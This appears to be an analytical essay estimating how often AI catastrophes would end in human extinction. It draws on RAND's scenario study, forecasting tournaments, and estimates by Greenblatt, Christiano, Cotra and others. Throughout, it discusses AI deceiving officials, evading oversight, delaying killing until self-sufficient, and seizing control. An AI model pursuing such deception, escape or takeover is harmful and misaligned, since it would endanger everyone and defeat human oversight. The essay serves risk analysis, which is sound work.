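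The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might bring AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI might deceive the officials who control them, or an AI might gain control of them without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even with all the world's warheads, an AI could not target everyone or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

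That finding is about survivors and doesn't address how likely an AI is to start such a war. In its critique of the study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that the full report treats deception and unauthorized control as serious risks. If that is right, AI adds more to the probability of a nuclear catastrophe than to the probability of extinction, so the ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk should be high for this part of the danger.

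The team expected that even a 99.99 percent lethal pathogen would leave enough survivors to revive the species. They thought someone could probably engineer deadlier pathogens, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to act again to reach them. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious in the passages that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, where the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

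The last scenario was deliberate damage to the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would leave people nowhere to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it could refute their hypothesis, although they could not say what AI would contribute to it.

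So at least one known physical means would leave no survivors if someone carried it out in full. In the formula for scattered groups of survivors after a nuclear war, it would be a shared cause that kills every group, however many there are. But it would require a huge industrial effort, which other people would probably notice and stop.

RAND concluded that an AI could cause extinction by any of these routes only if it had extinction as its objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding its actions, and could keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

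The need for an objective may help explain why the superforecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction as low as 18 percent. Suppose the chance is 2 percent, about their figure for nuclear war, when neither the AI nor anyone using it is aiming for extinction. For the overall figure to be 18 percent, about one AI catastrophe in six would have to come from an attempt at extinction that was certain to succeed, or one in three if such attempts succeeded half the time.

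RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is weaker than it looks, because it rests partly on the assumption that humans could stop the AI. In the climate scenario, the team reasoned that nobody could do so much damage by accident, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that had got around human oversight would not need to hide it. Like some of the tournament's participants, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such an AI might wipe people out through indifference while altering the environment.

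The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three means, and that nobody can predict what something much more intelligent than people would choose. One reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have given an example of another one. It is hard to put a probability on an unnamed weapon. But RAND's finding about the climate makes the objection less important, because even means that people already understand could leave no survivors.

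The Observatory also objects that an AI could gain control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI could gain control in a similar way, although the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would also need some way to enforce obedience. But RAND judged each scenario mainly by whether it could kill everyone starting when people still ran the world, which may be when extinction is hardest to cause.

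### Persistence and combined means

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat persistence as a separate factor in how dangerous an AI is, alongside capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and strategic skill. A system that keeps running can accumulate effects, retain what it has learned and change course when something fails. It needs no desire to survive, since ordinary design choices can keep it running. They add that running for a long time does not by itself make a system dangerous, because people can still keep it under tight control.

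A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a hostile AI's persistence could affect isolated survivors. Suppose there are 100 groups, and each attempt by the AI has a 10 percent chance of reaching any given group.

| Attempts | Chance of reaching a given group | Chance of reaching all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 20 | 88% | 1 in 430,000 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.7% |

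Being scattered protects people almost perfectly against a single disaster but gives them almost no protection against a hundred. The calculation assumes that the survivors never get better at hiding, that the AI never gets better at searching, and that the AI can keep going indefinitely.

An AI could also combine methods, and a good refuge from one hazard may be a poor refuge from another. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) reviews research on seven hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks, and finds no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. The RAND team wrote that a capable adversary might use several methods together, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone.

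Disasters can combine without anyone planning it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some of Earth's worst mass extinctions were probably so severe because several stresses reinforced each other. An AI, however, could choose a second hazard to kill the people who survived the first.

This creates a problem for anyone who estimates the chance of extinction by multiplying separate limits together. Suppose that three things protect people, remoteness, immunity and stored food, and that each fails in 10 percent of catastrophes. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

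0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of catastrophes, which gives a ratio of 1,000.

Now suppose that one AI catastrophe in ten involves an AI so capable that each protection fails 91 percent of the time, while in the other nine each fails 1 percent of the time. Any single protection still fails in 10 percent of catastrophes overall:

0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1

But the chance that all three fail together is now

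0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ = 0.075

The ratio has dropped from 1,000 to 13. Almost all of the extinction risk comes from the one AI in ten that can defeat all the protections. Each protection has the same failure rate in both cases, so a researcher who studied them one at a time would notice no difference.

The formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoids this mistake if forecasters estimate its last factor, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, for the kind of AI that can beat both prevention and response. Such an AI is probably far more capable than a typical one, and an estimate based on wars or natural pandemics would not account for that.

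RAND's four requirements can be misused in the same way. If each had a 50 percent chance of being met, multiplying those chances would give about 6 percent, but the true figure could be several times higher, because an AI that could run mines and factories without people would probably also be good at controlling physical systems and persuading people. Protections can also fail together for more ordinary reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery.

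### How long AI will need people

An AI that stops working soon after civilization collapses could not make 50 attempts at anything. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, describes one optimist's version of this argument. The optimist argues that present systems cannot sustain themselves without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI is robust enough to do so. If civilization collapsed, the AI would therefore stop working, and some people would outlive it.

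In the invented example, suppose the AI makes one attempt a year and has a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year. The chance that it lasts 50 years and reaches all 100 groups in that time falls from 60 percent to less than 5 percent. If the yearly chance of breaking down is 1 percent, it falls only to 36 percent.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, draws a different conclusion from the same dependence. In her newsletter, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. The AIs would need robots to repair power stations, mine raw materials and make new chips. She argues that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed the last people before reaching this point, so an AI that planned ahead would wait until then.

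*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable while robots build a self-contained economy. The AIs kill everyone who is left only after that economy is built. The story shows how AI systems' dependence on people could delay extinction without preventing it, but it is not evidence that any of this is likely.

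An AI that planned badly, or one carrying out a person's orders, might not wait until it could run without people. It could cause a catastrophe and then shut down when the power grid failed, leaving survivors. So while AI depends on people, AI catastrophes should be more survivable than later ones, and the ratio of catastrophes to extinctions should be higher.

For now, AI depends completely on people. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. She expects AI research to be the first exception, and says she would not be very surprised if AI could already make slow progress there alone. AI is much further from being able to make the chips, power plants and machinery it runs on without people, because that involves so much physical work.

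In 2026, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long AI will need humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people, which is probably less than 1 percent of humanity. An AI with the same needs could survive the death of most people if the right workers lived and had enough to eat. AI's dependence on humans is therefore much better protection against extinction than against catastrophe. Even an AI that needed only 10,000 workers would have to keep twice as many people alive as the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000.

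Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never happening.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Robot hands are far less sensitive than human ones, batteries run out, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week cannot replace a worker. He points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

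If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, their total output would reach about 10 million after ten years, pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and pass a billion in the seventeenth. If the robots wore out after a year, only about 5 million would be working at the end of the first decade. Cotra speaks of an AI civilization needing millions of bodies, which would fit her ten-year forecast. Lee has in mind between 100 million and a billion, and would start counting the years only once a good prototype exists.

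Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for chip factories, which are under great pressure to expand, than for the thousands of less profitable suppliers they depend on.

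Other papers also predict a gradual start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. Those robots could then build more, and growth would speed up. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that machine industry beyond Earth would take decades or even a century to develop, and would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialized tools for much of that time.

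The date when AI becomes self-sufficient greatly affects the share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction. Suppose these catastrophes are equally likely in every year until 2100, and that 2 percent of them end in extinction while AI depends on people, but 50 percent do once it is self-sufficient.

| When AI becomes self-sufficient | AI catastrophes that end in extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
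| In 10 years (Cotra's forecast) | 44% | 2.3 |
| In 50 years (Lee's median) | 18% | 5.7 |
| Not before 2100 | 2% | 50 |

The middle row happens to match the superforecasters' ratio for AI, but they gave no sign of having reasoned this way, and the percentages are invented, so different ones would give different results. The table shows that two people who agree completely about islands, immunity and food could still have ratios that differ by a factor of more than 20 because they disagree about robots.

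### Resistance and time

People would also fight back. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could win without superhuman intelligence. Systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. But in a physical conflict, their numbers would help only if they controlled enough machines or had enough people willing to act for them.

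AI currently needs so many workers that even a small fraction of them could stop it by refusing to work. Cotra warns that if it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might find enough people it could coerce or who would help willingly. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would not put up with it. According to a RAND paper on robotics, a software update might be enough to turn millions of robots over to a hostile AI.

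Governments have few good ways to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth to disable electronics, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none reliable. The first two would also damage systems that people depend on for food, water and medicine, and that damage would grow as more of the economy came to run on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

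A slow campaign would give people time to notice it and respond. That is a good reason to doubt RAND's climate scenario while people still control factories and monitor the atmosphere, since an AI would have to hide a vast industrial project until it was finished. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise in which participants wanted tougher infrastructure, a detailed plan written before the crisis began, and the ability to analyze AI and cyberattacks quickly.

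Extra time would help people much less if they had already lost their industry. After 30 years, a village that survived on fishing and simple farming would be no better defended, while an AI with its own factories could have built many more machines. Of the three replies, the one about AI's dependence on human workers weakens most directly as automation grows. The one about resistance weakens too, because much of people's power to resist comes from doing work that AI still needs.

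## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

An AI that had taken control of the world might kill everyone, deliberately or as a by-product of something else, but it might also ignore people or keep some of them alive. Human survival would depend more on the AI's aims than on remote islands or food stocks. AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking control, and such catastrophes should leave survivors much more often. The superforecasters' ratio of about 6 for AI may therefore combine some dangers with ratios near 50 and others with ratios near 1.

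### Misuse, accidents and takeover

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen. The AI makes the attack easier, but the victims still die of the disease, so the ratio should be close to the one for engineered pathogens in general. That ratio was 80 for the superforecasters and 3 for the biosecurity experts.

AI could also help cause a disaster by accident. A faulty AI warning system might start a nuclear war, or the AI systems running power and water supplies might all fail at once. No AI would be trying to kill the survivors, so the ratio should be about as high as for any other nuclear war or collapse. Some accidents would be harder to survive. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of profit-seeking AI systems that release so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

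After a successful takeover, nobody could stop the AI from killing the last survivors. The ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk could be close to 1 if the AI had no reason to spare anyone, but very high if it killed many people to gain power and then had no use for more killing.

The boundaries between kinds of AI catastrophe are blurry. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought a government might misuse an AI and then lose control of it. A takeover attempt might also kill many people but fail because the survivors defeat the AI.

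Forecasters also have to decide how much AI must contribute to a disaster before it counts as an AI disaster. On one of the study's questions, a disaster counted if it would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. A skeptical participant said it was hard to think of anything short of an asteroid impact that could kill 60 percent of humanity and wouldn't involve AI in a major way. A forecaster who counts this way will include many wars and pandemics that would have been possible without AI, which raises the ratio for AI.

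### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main claim is that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says they expect people to lose control of such an AI by default. Soares had not softened his position when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy interviewed him in 2026 for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

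The argument applies even if the AI doesn't hate people. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A worried participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that an AI willing to kill 60 percent of humanity would very likely not care about the rest either.

A skeptic in the study replied that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. That is a fair answer to the idea that an AI would pursue every last person, but a weaker one to Soares, because cockroaches do well in the places people build, while humans might not be able to live in what an AI built.

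In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares limits his argument to an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and other sentient life. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone would survive is over whether an AI that took control would be that indifferent.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. These questions mainly concern whether a takeover will happen, and much less what would follow one. If takeovers are less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares think, the chances of a deadly takeover and of extinction through takeover fall by the same proportion. The ratio of catastrophe to extinction then stays the same for takeovers but rises for AI as a whole, because misuse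 and accidents make up more of the remaining catastrophes.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials. But he thinks even a very weak motive could prevent this, because keeping people alive would take so little of the AI's resources.

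He estimates that it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Over the long run, the delay would cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI could ever reach, nearly all of them in space. An AI with only a trace of concern might not bother to preserve the Earth. It could keep people in a shelter while it destroyed everything outside, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might cost only a trillionth. (Greenblatt counts scanning as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.)

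The AI's concern for humans could be left over from its training, or it could come from trade. If the AI expected to meet aliens who cared about human survival, it might keep people alive so that the aliens would give it something in return. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. One such party might be people in another part of reality who had managed to control their AI.

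Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a weak motive to spare people, and about a 20 percent chance that a weak motive would not be enough. The chance that people survive the industrial growth for this reason is then

0.85 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68

or about 70 percent. A weak motive might fail if the AI was in a hurry, or if it was racing against other AIs and could not afford even a small delay. The AI might also never get around to it, since human organizations seldom do a good job of tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt puts the chance of a much stronger motive at perhaps 30 percent, and expects that it would usually overcome these obstacles.

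A commenter on the post accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter argued that training that gave an AI real concern for people would probably have worked well enough to prevent the takeover. The commenter thought a distorted concern was more likely, such as a wish to fill the world with crude simulated humans who praise the AI. For trade with aliens to protect humans, the commenter added, the aliens would have to care so much about losing humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

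Changing one input in Greenblatt's calculation from 85 percent to 12.5 percent lowers the chance that weak concern saves people from about 70 percent to 10 percent. Nobody has a good way to measure that input. Studying current AI systems may show whether training can produce some concern for people, but not whether that concern would survive in a system able to seize power. A weak preference could also disappear over a long plan, because each step gives the AI another chance to choose something it wants more.

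Sparing people might mean giving up more than a billionth of an AI's resources if the AI was impatient. A worried participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues asked why an AI would leave the Earth's resources to people during its first expansion into space, when resources would be scarcest. A skeptic pointed out that virtually all resources are beyond the Earth, so the AI should ignore the planet and leave quickly. But an AI would need mines, factories and energy on Earth to leave, and Greenblatt's estimate assumes that it would accept a short delay at that stage.

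### Deaths during a takeover

Greenblatt divides the deaths into three causes and gives rough estimates for each.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

Weak concern for people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because killing people might make the AI more likely to win. A less powerful AI might kill more people, since they would be a greater threat to it. But it might also need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to keep the death toll down. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic.

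The first two rows have ratios of about 2. The takeover itself probably has a higher ratio, because an AI that needs to defeat armies and governments has less reason to kill everyone than one dismantling the planet.

Greenblatt doesn't say how many takeovers would kill at least a tenth of humanity, but his figures set limits. In the 75 percent of takeovers that don't cause extinction, about 35 percent of people die on average. That average is possible only if at least 28 percent of these takeovers kill a tenth or more. Adding the takeovers that do cause extinction, between 46 and 100 percent of all takeovers must be that deadly. The chance that a deadly takeover ends in extinction is therefore between 25 and 55 percent, a ratio between 1.8 and 4. (His definition allows up to 300 years for the extinction, so the chance by 2100 could be lower.)

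### Takeover without mass death

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models act as intended, also expects many people to survive a takeover. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead, and perhaps a 50 percent chance of "doom" of some kind. People could easily confuse the two numbers. He later published a more detailed set of estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists.

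| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| AI takeover in which most people die | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any of these ways | 46% |

Half of the takeovers in this forecast kill most people. The takeover figure includes a 7 percent chance that the AIs people build stay under control but then build smarter AIs that take over. The last row is the sum of 22, 9 and 15 percent and covers the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

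On Christiano's numbers, humanity is more than twice as likely to ruin its future (46 percent) as to lose most of its people (20 percent). Dividing 20 by 46 gives 0.43. A ratio of catastrophe to extinction couldn't be that low, because nearly all extinctions start as catastrophes. This ratio is possible only because more than half of Christiano's existential catastrophes leave most people alive.

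Suppose an AI took power without killing anyone, kept everyone fed and healthy, and never again let people make an important decision. This could be an existential catastrophe, as could a bloodless but permanent human dictatorship, but neither would count as a catastrophe or an extinction.

Humanity could also go extinct without a catastrophe. The skeptic who thought AI would play a part in almost any disaster also wondered why an immortal AI would hurry to kill people when it could slowly sterilize them.

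Other estimates also treat losing control to AI and human extinction as separate outcomes. Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and used them to set starting probabilities. The expected share of the world under AI control was far higher than the chance of extinction, and existential risk fell in between. He calls the exercise rough, and its results depend on which events count as similar.

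A commenter on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, though their probabilities were otherwise similar to the worried group's. One of the worried participants moved a little in the same direction during the study, cutting their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65 to 55 percent and tentatively giving 10 percent to a takeover that people survived, for instance because the AI kept some of them to trade with aliens.

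### A mixture of catastrophes

How often a typical AI catastrophe ends in extinction depends on how many of the catastrophes are deadly takeovers. Let t be their share, a the chance that a deadly takeover ends in extinction, and b the same chance for misuse and accidents. Then

P(extinction | AI catastrophe) = t × a + (1 − t) × b

and rearranging gives

t = (P(extinction | AI catastrophe) − b) / (a − b)

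As an illustration with assumed inputs, suppose that misuse and accidents end in extinction 1 time in 50, roughly the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, and deadly takeovers 1 time in 2. The superforecasters' forecasts for AI imply that 0.38 / 2.13, or about 18 percent, of AI catastrophes end in extinction. For them,

t = (0.178 − 0.02) / (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.33

so about a third of AI catastrophes are deadly takeovers. The AI experts' figure of 25 percent implies that about half are.

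The implied chance of a deadly takeover is much higher for the AI experts than for the superforecasters, even though their ratios, 4 and 6, are similar. It is nearly 6 percent for the AI experts, about half of their 12 percent, and 0.7 percent for the superforecasters, a third of their 2.13 percent. In this illustration, deadly takeovers account for more than 90 percent of the extinction risk for both groups.

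The next table shows how the share of deadly takeovers changes with the assumptions.

| Chance of extinction from misuse or accident | Chance of extinction from a deadly takeover | Share of takeovers, superforecasters | Share of takeovers, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 4 | 69% | 100% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 33% | 48% |
| 1 in 50 | 9 in 10 | 18% | 26% |
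| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 10% | 19% |

The share of AI catastrophes that must be takeovers to explain the superforecasters' forecasts hardly changes if the assumed chance that a misuse or accident catastrophe kills everyone falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. It depends much more on the chance that a deadly takeover kills everyone. If that chance is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, only a small share need to be takeovers. If it is at the low end of Greenblatt's range, more than two-thirds must be.

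Some assumptions are inconsistent with the forecasts. If every AI catastrophe were an engineered pandemic, and the biosecurity experts were right that one in three of those would kill everyone, then 33 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction even without a takeover. That is higher than either group's figure for AI.

The same calculation could explain why the ratio for AI is so much lower for later deadlines. With the original inputs, the superforecasters' ratio of 100 by 2030 implies that none of the AI catastrophes up to then are deadly takeovers. The implied share is about 5 percent by 2050, when their ratio is 24, and a third by 2100. For the AI experts, the share rises from 7 percent by 2030 to nearly 40 percent by 2050 and about half by 2100.

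A rise like this is plausible because misuse needs less capable AI than a takeover does. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control of AI. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

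These shares leave out takeovers that kill few people. Christiano thinks most people die in only half of takeovers. If he is right, and the other half kill less than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' 0.7 percent chance of a deadly takeover would imply about a 1.4 percent chance of any takeover, almost four times their forecast of extinction from AI.

### What skeptics and worriers disagree about

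The Forecasting Research Institute study that Karger described in his interview included two groups who disagreed about AI: 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants. The full report by Rosenberg and colleagues has separate figures for the chance of a catastrophe and for what would follow, which help show where the groups differ. By the end of the study, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the worried group's was 20 percent.

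The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. This definition excluded a takeover that left people numerous and prosperous. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. In a later survey, they gave separate probabilities for several kinds of extinction and for losing more than half the population without extinction. The survey rows for extinction and for losing over half of humanity are sums of medians, so they are approximate.

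| Forecast by 2100 | Worried | Skeptics | Worried figure divided by skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 60% of humanity in five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Implied chance that the first leads to the second | 63% | 12% | 5 |
| AI costs humanity over half its population, including by extinction (survey) | 20.5% | 1.05% | 20 |
| Extinction caused by AI (survey) | 15.5% | 0.05% | 290 |
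| Implied chance that the loss is total (survey) | 76% | 5% | 15 |

The groups disagree about both how likely AI is to kill most of humanity and how likely such a disaster is to become existential. On the five-year question, their forecasts differ 32-fold on the first and only about fivefold on the second. In the survey, the gaps are closer in size, at 20-fold and 15-fold. These gaps should be wider than among forecasters in general, because the organizers of this study chose people with opposing views on extinction or existential catastrophe. In the main tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which they put at 25 percent and 18 percent respectively.

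Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree about more than whether a few people would survive, though that possibility still matters to the skeptics. One of the questions that would change the skeptics' estimates most was whether superforecasters in 2030 would be over 90 percent sure that technology able to cause human extinction would exist by 2100. The answer would not change the median worried participant's estimate, presumably because that participant already assumes a sufficiently capable AI could find a way to kill everyone.

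The groups also expect different kinds of extinction.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Worried | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |

Misuse accounts for about half of the skeptics' extinction risk but only 3 percent of the worried group's. This is a reason to doubt that the mixture calculation describes what superforecasters believe, because it attributes more than 90 percent of their extinction risk to takeovers. The skeptics are a small and selected group, but they evidently did not think humanity would nearly always survive misuse. The survey asked about people who use AI to try to kill everyone, and such people would be much more likely to cause extinction than those who start an ordinary war.

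Both groups gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some skeptics argued that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, or that people would keep the most important tasks. If they are right, most AI catastrophes this century will happen while people still hold power, and the ratio should be high.

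The skeptics were less optimistic about how well people would live. They gave a 7.6 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad in the typical country. About 6.5 percentage points of that were for futures in which life was very bad but at least half the population remained, such as a worldwide surveillance state. The worried group gave such futures only a 3 percent chance.
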